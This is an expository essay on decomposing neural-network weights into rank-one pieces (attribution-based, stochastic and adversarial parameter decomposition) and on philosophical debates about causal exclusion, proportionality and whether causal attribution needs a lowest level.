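Sparse autoencoders decompose a network's activations. The weights that produce those activations stay the same on every input, so several researchers have proposed decomposing the weights instead. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, argues that reading a model's activations does not by itself explain the computations that produced them.

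Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single vector in the space of all the weights implements it. Changing the weights along this vector would change the output on inputs that use the fact, while removing the vector would have no effect on other inputs. They are therefore proposing a way to find the kind of part that Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) denied their Network A had for "Dogs have fur".

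### Splitting a matrix

A matrix of four weights is enough to show the idea:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each piece on the right is a rank-one matrix, which is a column multiplied by a row. The row is the direction the piece reads from its input, and the column is the direction in which it writes its output. On the input (1, 1), the first piece reads 2 and writes (4, 2), while the second reads 0 and writes nothing. Halving or deleting the second piece therefore leaves the output at (4, 2), even though all four weights in $W$ contribute to that output. On the input (1, −1), only the second piece affects the output.

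We could also have split $W$ into its two columns, but then each of these inputs would need both pieces. The first split is better only because of the inputs we chose. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), each would need only one column but both pieces of the first split. The parts therefore depend on the data as well as on the weights.

### From attribution to adversarial ablation

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method from Braun and colleagues, made every part as large as the whole network. It used gradients to estimate which parts mattered on an input, kept a fixed number of them and trained those to reproduce the network's output. This worked on toy networks, but it needed a lot of memory and gave good results only if the researchers chose the right number of parts to keep.

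In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to rank-one pieces and replaced the gradients with a learned prediction of how far each piece could be ablated. They tested this prediction by ablating pieces at random.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied a version of this to GPT-2 small, using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found pieces in the first feedforward block that were active only on one athlete's name. Suppressing the corresponding directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict that athlete's sport and had little effect on its prediction for the other. This could mean that the fact has its own place in the weights, or only that the edit stopped the model from recognising the name. They also warn that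 when a decomposition covers so few inputs, training can write new computations into the unused pieces.

The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a complete language model. It has four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
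- The output survives any ablation of the remaining pieces, whether partial or complete and in any combination.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Training works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a small remainder, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. For each token, let a second network predict the importance $g_c$ of every piece, from 0 (dispensable) to 1 (indispensable).
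3. Multiply each piece by $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ lies between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, and a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The remainder always counts as dispensable.
4. Choose the values $r_c$ in two ways: at random, and by gradient ascent so as to damage the model's predictions as much as possible.
5. Adjust the pieces and the second network to keep the predictions close to the original ones while making the importances and the remainder small. Penalise pieces that are important very often, which discourages a single piece from serving two unrelated computations.

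The third requirement should prevent feature splitting. Suppose a matrix copies its input, and the inputs are three unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart. If we only had to reproduce the output from the important pieces, we could use three pieces, each copying one input, and keep one at a time. But the pieces for the other two inputs also respond to the first input, (1, 0). Switching on one of them changes the output to (1.25, −0.43), and switching on both changes it to (1.5, 0). The adversary would find these errors. Training therefore favours two pieces that together copy everything, although each input then needs both.

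### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and decomposed all its weight matrices except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but training used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these were important for any one token.

The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces switched on. The last column gives the fraction of its original training that the model had needed to predict text equally well.

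| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row means that the important pieces alone do no better than the model did after an eighth of its training, even though the differences in loss look small. The third requirement is also only partly met. With 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means no difference. With 160 steps it was 25, so ablating some combinations of supposedly dispensable pieces ruins the output.

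VPD damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. Much of this advantage came from the training objective, because transcoders normally learn to reproduce the output of a feedforward block, whereas VPD learns to preserve the model's final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the best of them did better than VPD under their own training conditions. One set raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders trained on clean inputs raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained the errors of earlier transcoders, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test. This suggests that the transcoders were fitted to one test setting and that VPD stayed closer to the model's own computation.

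The other main comparison was of feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of pieces available to VPD eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their latents. This is good evidence that VPD does not divide its pieces further just because more are available.

A second test is less convincing. In it, 57% of the latents in a small transcoder resembled more than one latent in a larger transcoder, while only 2.7% of the pieces in a VPD decomposition resembled more than one piece in a larger decomposition. But pieces from different VPD runs often resemble each other too little to count as a match, so few of them could have had more than one.

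VPD can also decompose attention, which transcoders for feedforward blocks leave out. Most of the pieces in the second layer's attention had weights in several heads, although heads are usually treated as separate units. One pair of pieces, active on nearly every token, makes the model attend to the tokens just before the current one. Ablating the first piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it, while ablating other pieces of the same matrix made no visible difference. An experimenter who ablated one head at a time would have split this mechanism into several parts.

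Finally, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model by hand. They chose a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but barely responds to that character elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked. The edit confirms that the piece detects emoticons, but it provides no evidence about how the piece originally affected the model's output, because it discarded the direction that the piece originally wrote.

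### What the ablations add to the evidence

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for the smallest set that predicts "her" when everything else is switched off. They found six pieces, which raised the probability to 0.895. Some carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and others detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. But when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to switch on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A second search, which included the adversary from the start, kept 150 pieces, and these still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under adversarial ablation.

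The six pieces alone can produce the word, but in the full model, pieces that favor other words are also active, and something has to counteract them. Many circuit studies look for a small set of parts that reproduces a behavior by itself, so they may have missed the parts that counteract competing pieces.

An adversary can also produce combinations that never occur in the working network, much as a badly chosen swap can produce an unnatural state. The result would be hard to interpret on its own, but in a second example ordinary ablation matched the adversary's result. The model has to close the bracket in "< u , v", and it gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the circuit's second-layer attention outputs from the full model reduced this to 0.015. Removing the same outputs made no difference when only the circuit's pieces were switched on, so this simpler test had hidden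 a real dependence.

Ablating pieces in every combination also detects causes that cancel each other out, which whole-state patching cannot do. If one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing either one changes the output, so both have to count as important in VPD.

The requirement does not, however, determine how to divide credit between redundant causes. In the max network, where either of two parts is enough, we can meet it by marking $A$ as important and $B$ as dispensable, or the reverse. The requirement identifies a set of pieces that is enough whatever happens to the rest, but more than one set can qualify.

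It is also unclear how robust the pieces should be. Suppose 100 inactive pieces each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Together they have almost no effect, but an adversary who removes only the 50 that subtract shifts the output by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count such noise as part of the mechanism, so they make the adversary use the same ablations on many texts when they evaluate a decomposition. They admit they have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to demand, and suggest using the ablations researchers are likely to perform as a guide.

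The second network is another reason not to relax the requirement much. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and it takes the whole text as input, including tokens after the one it is evaluating. A network of this size could probably select pieces that give the right answer for the wrong reason, as an unrestricted alignment map can. The ablations limit this because the network has no control over the pieces it marks as dispensable.

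### Whether the same pieces come back

If VPD found the network's real parts, it should find them again from a different random start. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with the most similar piece from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that pieces read, 0.48 for those they write and 0.28 for whole pieces. The whole-piece figure is lower partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of their read and write similarities, but it is still far above the 0.01 for untrained pieces. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.35 to 0.44, while those trained in the usual way, to reproduce activations, scored 0.61 to 0.81.

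Some of this disagreement may be harmless. A two-dimensional identity matrix, which copies its input, can be split into two pieces along any pair of perpendicular directions, so two runs could split it differently and still describe the same mechanism. Grouping the pieces that belong together should then make the runs agree, but the similarity of the grouped components was only 0.32. The grouping method was not carefully tuned, so this result doesn't rule out a common set of mechanisms, but it gives little support for one. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions.

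### Clustering and the return of grain

A rank-one piece belongs to a single matrix, so most mechanisms must consist of several pieces. To group them, Bushnaq and colleagues look for the grouping with the lowest cost

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is roughly the number of pieces in it. The first term is the cost of stating which groups an input uses, which favours a few large groups. The second is the cost of describing the pieces in those groups, which favours small ones. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance.

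Consider two pieces that are important equally often. If $p$ is the chance that one is important when the other is, merging them lowers the cost when

$$\alpha < \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 1$, two pieces merge if they occur together more than about 13% of the time. With $\alpha = 10$, the threshold is about 60%. The network's weights don't determine which value of $\alpha$ is right. VPD removes one source of the regress, since extra capacity no longer produces finer parts, but researchers still have to choose the grain by setting $\alpha$. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version could offer a range of resolutions, from short, rough descriptions of a computation to long, exact ones.

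Earlier versions of the method differed in how finely they divided the same weights. In a toy network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, the attribution-based method divided the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey found 50 pieces in the same matrix that were always active together, and concluded that the matrix was a single component. They attributed the earlier result to a poor choice of how many components to keep. Their own method also divided the matrix further when they penalised importance more heavily, though the 2026 paper attributes most of that to a technical flaw that has since been corrected.

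The data also limit which circuits VPD can separate. In a discussion below the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader objected that the circuits most worth understanding may be in use on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find such circuits, as it did with attention to previous tokens, but can't separate two that are always in use at the same time. As with changes of sentiment that always come with changes of topic, finer parts may exist that can't be distinguished from the evidence.

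### The gap in scale

The announcement describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" and mentions networks with trillions of parameters. A network with one trillion would be about 15,000 times the size of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. They expect larger models to need a larger second network and perhaps a stronger adversary. Interpreting the pieces may be just as hard as finding them. Even in this small model, the circuit behind a single "her" had 150 pieces, and the researchers traced only its two strongest paths.

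## Does causal attribution need a lowest level?

Larger sparse autoencoders split latents into finer ones, and researchers who decompose the weights still have to choose how coarsely to group the pieces. If every pattern to which we attribute an effect consists of finer patterns, without end, then the effect might always be due to something smaller, or it might only follow that a causal claim has to specify its level of detail. Philosophers of mind have debated for decades a similar question about whether effects we attribute to thoughts should instead be attributed to the underlying brain states.

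### If the neurons are enough

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is the best-known case for giving all the credit to the lower level. Baltimore (2013), in *Type Physicalism and Causal Exclusion*, sets it out in numbered steps for mental and physical properties. Applied to a network, it runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose a pattern $M$ in one layer causes a pattern $M^*$ in the next.
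2. The activations $P^*$ of the next layer determine whether $M^*$ is present, so $M$ can cause $M^*$ only by causing $P^*$.
3. The activations $P$ of the first layer, which determine whether $M$ is present, are already sufficient for $P^*$.
4. $M$ is not the same thing as $P$, because other activations could also have contained $M$.
5. Therefore $P^*$ has two sufficient causes at the same time.

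Kim's exclusion principle allows an event only one sufficient cause at a time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination. Outside those cases, if the activations of individual units are sufficient to cause the network's output, the pattern they form is not a further cause of it.

In a network, the third step is true by construction, so the obvious objection is to the principle itself. Melnyk offers a simple counterexample in his review of Kim's 2005 book *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*. Drinking five whiskeys was sufficient to make him tipsy, and so was drinking the alcohol in them. These are different causes, because whiskey isn't pure alcohol, but they are too closely related for one to rule out the other.

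In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Block (2003) questions the idea of causal work behind the principle. If the activations and the pattern each do all the causal work, there seems to be more work than the effect requires. Block replies that we can't add up work this way if causation depends on causal laws and such laws exist at several levels.

Kim defends his view by imagining that the physical cause is absent and everything else is as similar as possible. In that situation, a sufficient higher-level cause would have to produce the effect without a physical cause. Block thinks this is the wrong situation to imagine. If Cain and Abel had eaten different molecules of the same foods for ten years, different molecules would have been involved in the strangling, but Abel would still have died. Likewise, if a network's activations had been slightly different, they might well have contained the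 same pattern, and the next layer would still have had a neural cause.

### Draining away

The exclusion principle also counts against neurons. A computer chip stores an activation as a string of bits, and each bit as a physical state of its circuits. If activations exclude patterns as causes, then by the same reasoning circuits exclude activations, and particles exclude circuits. Anyone who uses the principle to favour neurons over directions has to explain why it doesn't rule out neurons too.

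Block's main objection is that if there is no lowest level, each level would lose its causal powers to the one below, and nothing would cause anything. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that nobody knows whether cancer ever causes death, because physicists don't know whether matter has a bottom level. Block attributes the absurdity of this argument to the exclusion principle.

Schaffer (2003), in *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, agrees that it is an open question whether matter has a lowest level. Physicists have moved from atoms to protons and electrons and then to quarks, and some have announced the end of the search too early. Max Born, for example, reportedly said in 1928 that physics would be over in six months. Schaffer recommends withholding belief, but finds an endless series of levels more attractive because it would make the entities at every level equally real.

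Kim first replied that a property competes only with other properties of the same object. On this view, Socrates' goodness does not lose its powers to his cells, because it depends on his honesty and courage, which are also properties of Socrates. Block answers that powers could still drain from Socrates' mental properties to his neurological ones, then to his biochemical ones, and so on. Baltimore adds Thomas Bontly's argument that causes in different objects often compete, as when we ask whether an icy road or a drunk driver caused an accident.

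Kim's better reply relies on identity. Being a water molecule just is having two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom bonded in a certain way, and nothing can exclude itself. The draining stops wherever such an identity holds. Kim also answered Block directly in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003), which includes a revised version of the exclusion argument.

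Identity works only if a property has a single composition. Block points out that diamond is crystalline and glass is not, yet both are rigid, and the same law of motion applies to both while they stay rigid. Kim usually responds to such cases by dividing the higher-level property into several, one for each composition.

This response has a drawback when applied to networks. Suppose an output neuron fires when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. Infinitely many pairs of activations meet this condition, and each would count as a separate property. We could still predict the output for every pair, but we would lose the one fact that explains all the predictions, which is that the sum exceeds 1.

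### Causes in proportion to their effects

The main alternative to exclusion comes from Stephen Yablo, who argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect. His example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color was sufficient for the pecking, but the pigeon would have pecked at any shade of red. Redness is the better candidate for the cause because it is specific enough to produce the pecking and no more specific than necessary. James Woodward later expressed a similar idea in terms of variables, where different values of the cause variable should correspond to differences in the effect.

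Suppose the activations in the network are 0.7 and 0.6, so the output neuron fires:

| Candidate cause | Sufficient for firing? | Necessary for firing? |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1 = 0.7$ and $h_2 = 0.6$ | Yes | No, since (0.8, 0.6) also works |
| $h_1 = 0.7$ | No, since (0.7, 0.2) fails | No, since (0.5, 0.6) also works |
| $h_1 + h_2 > 0$ | No, since (0.7, 0.2) fails | Yes |
| $h_1 + h_2 > 1$ | Yes | Yes |

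Whether the downstream neuron fires depends on whether the sum is above 1. The exact pair of values is more specific than the explanation requires, and the first neuron alone is not enough. The exact pair is still a cause on the interventionist account, because changing it to (0.1, 0.1) stops the downstream neuron from firing. Woodward treats proportionality as a reason to prefer one true causal claim to another, which fits this case well.

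Proportionality can also favour the finer description. If the output neuron passes on the amount by which the sum exceeds 1, here 0.3, then "above 1" is too coarse to explain that amount, and the exact sum is the proportional cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* draws a similar distinction for human action. A belief may explain why someone hailed a cab, while the underlying brain state explains the particular way they did it. How fine the description should be therefore depends on which effect we want to explain.

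Which variable is the better choice also depends on the alternatives we consider, as Laura Franklin-Hall objected in 2016. Suppose an experimenter compares only (0.7, 0.6) with (0.2, 0.1). The neuron fires for the first pair and not for the second, so the exact pair predicts the output as well as whether the sum is above or below 1. The sum is the better choice only if the comparison includes other pairs.

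Even all the states that the network's inputs produce may not be enough to distinguish an attribution to $h_1$ from an attribution to the sum. If $h_2$ were 0.6 on every input, "$h_1$ above 0.4" would match the output just as well as the sum. An experimenter would have to set $h_2$ to an unusual value to distinguish the two, and would then risk measuring something that never happens in normal operation.

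Some variables are proportional for trivial reasons. In any network, "being in a state from which the network answers 'yes'" is both necessary and sufficient for that answer, but it explains nothing. An unrestricted alignment map allows variables like this. Proportionality is therefore useful for choosing among variables only after another criterion, such as a limit on complexity or success on new tasks, has excluded those defined by the answer.

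An experimenter also needs to specify the intervention. Both (0.7, 0.6) and (9, −7.7) set the sum to 1.3, but a second output neuron that depends only on $h_1$ would respond differently to them. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that successful experiments often rely on unstated restrictions on which actions count as a given intervention. Here, the experimenter could specify that the edit moves the state only along the direction (1, 1).

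### Can a coarse description carry more information?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a bolder claim for higher levels. With Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, he argued in 2013 that a coarse description of a system can carry more causal information than a fine one. Their measure, effective information, is the mutual information between a cause $C$ and its effect $E$ when an experimenter sets $C$ to each of its possible states equally often:

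$$\mathrm{EI} = I(C;E), \qquad C \text{ uniform}.$$

Consider a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven. From the eighth, it always returns to the eighth. Knowing the exact current state then tells us

$$\mathrm{EI}_{\text{fine}} = 3 - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 7 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

about the next one. If we group the first seven states together, we get a system of two states, each of which always leads to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence.

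The increase comes from changing how often the experimenter sets each state. The experimenter chooses the eighth state one time in eight in the fine description and half the time in the coarse one. If the experimenter also chooses it half the time in the fine description, and spreads the other half evenly over the first seven states, the fine description also carries 1 bit. When the interventions match in this way, a coarse description can never carry more information than the fine one, because setting a coarse state affects what follows only through the fine state that realises it.

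Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that the uniform distribution has nothing to do with the system under study. Hoel compares choosing a scale to choosing a good code for a noisy telephone line. This helps explain why some groupings are convenient for an experimenter who wants reliable control, but it gives no reason to think that the group of seven has causal powers that its members lack.

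A more modest claim is enough to answer Kim. Knowing that the sum is above 1 is as good as knowing both activations for predicting whether the output neuron fires. The coarse description leaves out only differences that don't affect whether it fires.

### One decomposition or many

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a network has one correct set of parts. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that it does. They hold that training gives a network an internal structure that amounts to a unique, implicit explanation of its behavior, which they call the ur-explanation. An explanation is faithful if the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own, a stricter test than predicting the right answer.

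But matching a network's activations doesn't determine its parts. One autoencoder might have separate latents for "dog" and "labrador", while another has a "labrador" latent that absorbs the dog direction. Both can reconstruct the same state exactly, so they are equally faithful by this measure. They suggest different edits, and the network has a definite response to each edit. There may well be a single correct account of how the network responds to all possible edits, but more than one list of parts is compatible with it.

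Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject what they call "the One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating only one of these levels as real. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation and be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Feature splitting would then be a defect only if there were a single correct level of detail.

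This seems right about the level of detail, but the comparison with biology is imperfect. Ion channels are parts of neurons, whereas a larger autoencoder's latent for "blue square" is a combination of two latents from a smaller one. The larger autoencoder's list of latents may therefore not simply be a more detailed version of the smaller one's. Even under pluralism, a failed test still counts against an attribution, whatever its purpose. For example, the subspaces that Boundless DAS found for the carry in written addition did not control it.

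Features may not even be the basic units. Daniel Dennett described a designer who criticised a rival chess program for thinking it should get its queen out early. The program contained no explicit statement of this aim, and the tendency resulted from many rules about other things. A language model may likewise have tendencies that no direction represents. It may also use directions that have no meaning in terms of its input, much as a program uses a counter to keep track of a loop. A catalogue of features would miss these tendencies and might misdescribe these directions. Explaining either would require tracing the computation, and an experimenter might have to attribute the effect to a large set of weights.

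### Harmless and vicious regresses

An infinite regress is a series in which each member leads to another and there is no last one. Some regresses are harmless. For example, every natural number has a successor, and hardly anyone considers this a problem for arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, whether a regress is objectionable can depend on what we want from a theory.

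The entry's example comes from F. H. Bradley. Suppose we explain "the apple is red" by saying that the apple is bound to redness. This is another statement of the same kind, so explaining it seems to require a further binding, and so on without end. The series doesn't explain such statements to anyone who finds all of them mysterious. But if we only want to know what makes the statements true, one fact about the apple may be enough for the whole series.

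Most experimental claims about networks form a harmless regress, because dividing a component further does not make earlier results false. Suppose that ablating a two-dimensional subspace lowers the score of the right answer by 5. Researchers then divide the subspace into two directions, and find that ablating one lowers the score by 5 while ablating the other does nothing. The first result is still correct, because the same edit on the same inputs still has the same effect, but they have learned that the subspace was larger than it needed to be. If the useful direction also divides, the second result will remain correct for the same reason. Each claim has its own experiment, and none of them requires a final list of parts.

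Some divisions don't change which claim is proportional. Schaffer calls a division boring if the properties of the whole determine those of the parts. If a latent splits into two that are always active together in a fixed ratio, we can still use the original latent to explain the network's normal behavior.

Other claims are less secure. A part's share of influence can change when we divide something else, as it does in the small networks with redundant copies. The claim that sentiment alone produced an answer may also be false if the direction for sentiment also encodes topic. We can test for this using texts in which topic and sentiment vary separately, without knowing whether sentiment itself has parts.

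The regress becomes vicious if only indivisible parts can be causes. We then couldn't make any causal claim about a latent, or about any of its components, until we had shown that it doesn't divide. One might defend this requirement by arguing that each level inherits its causal powers from the level below, so the powers must originate somewhere. Trogdon, in *Inheritance Arguments for Fundamentality*, finds arguments from inherited causal capacity more plausible than those from inherited reality, but concludes that they cover only special cases. Even if causal powers need an origin, an experimenter can measure what a pattern does without finding that origin.

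The regress is a problem for some practical aims. Suppose a company wants to certify a model as safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. A latent that looks harmless might be a mixture with a rare, dangerous component, which a finer division would reveal. The company would need evidence that its list was complete and that no further division would reveal anything dangerous.
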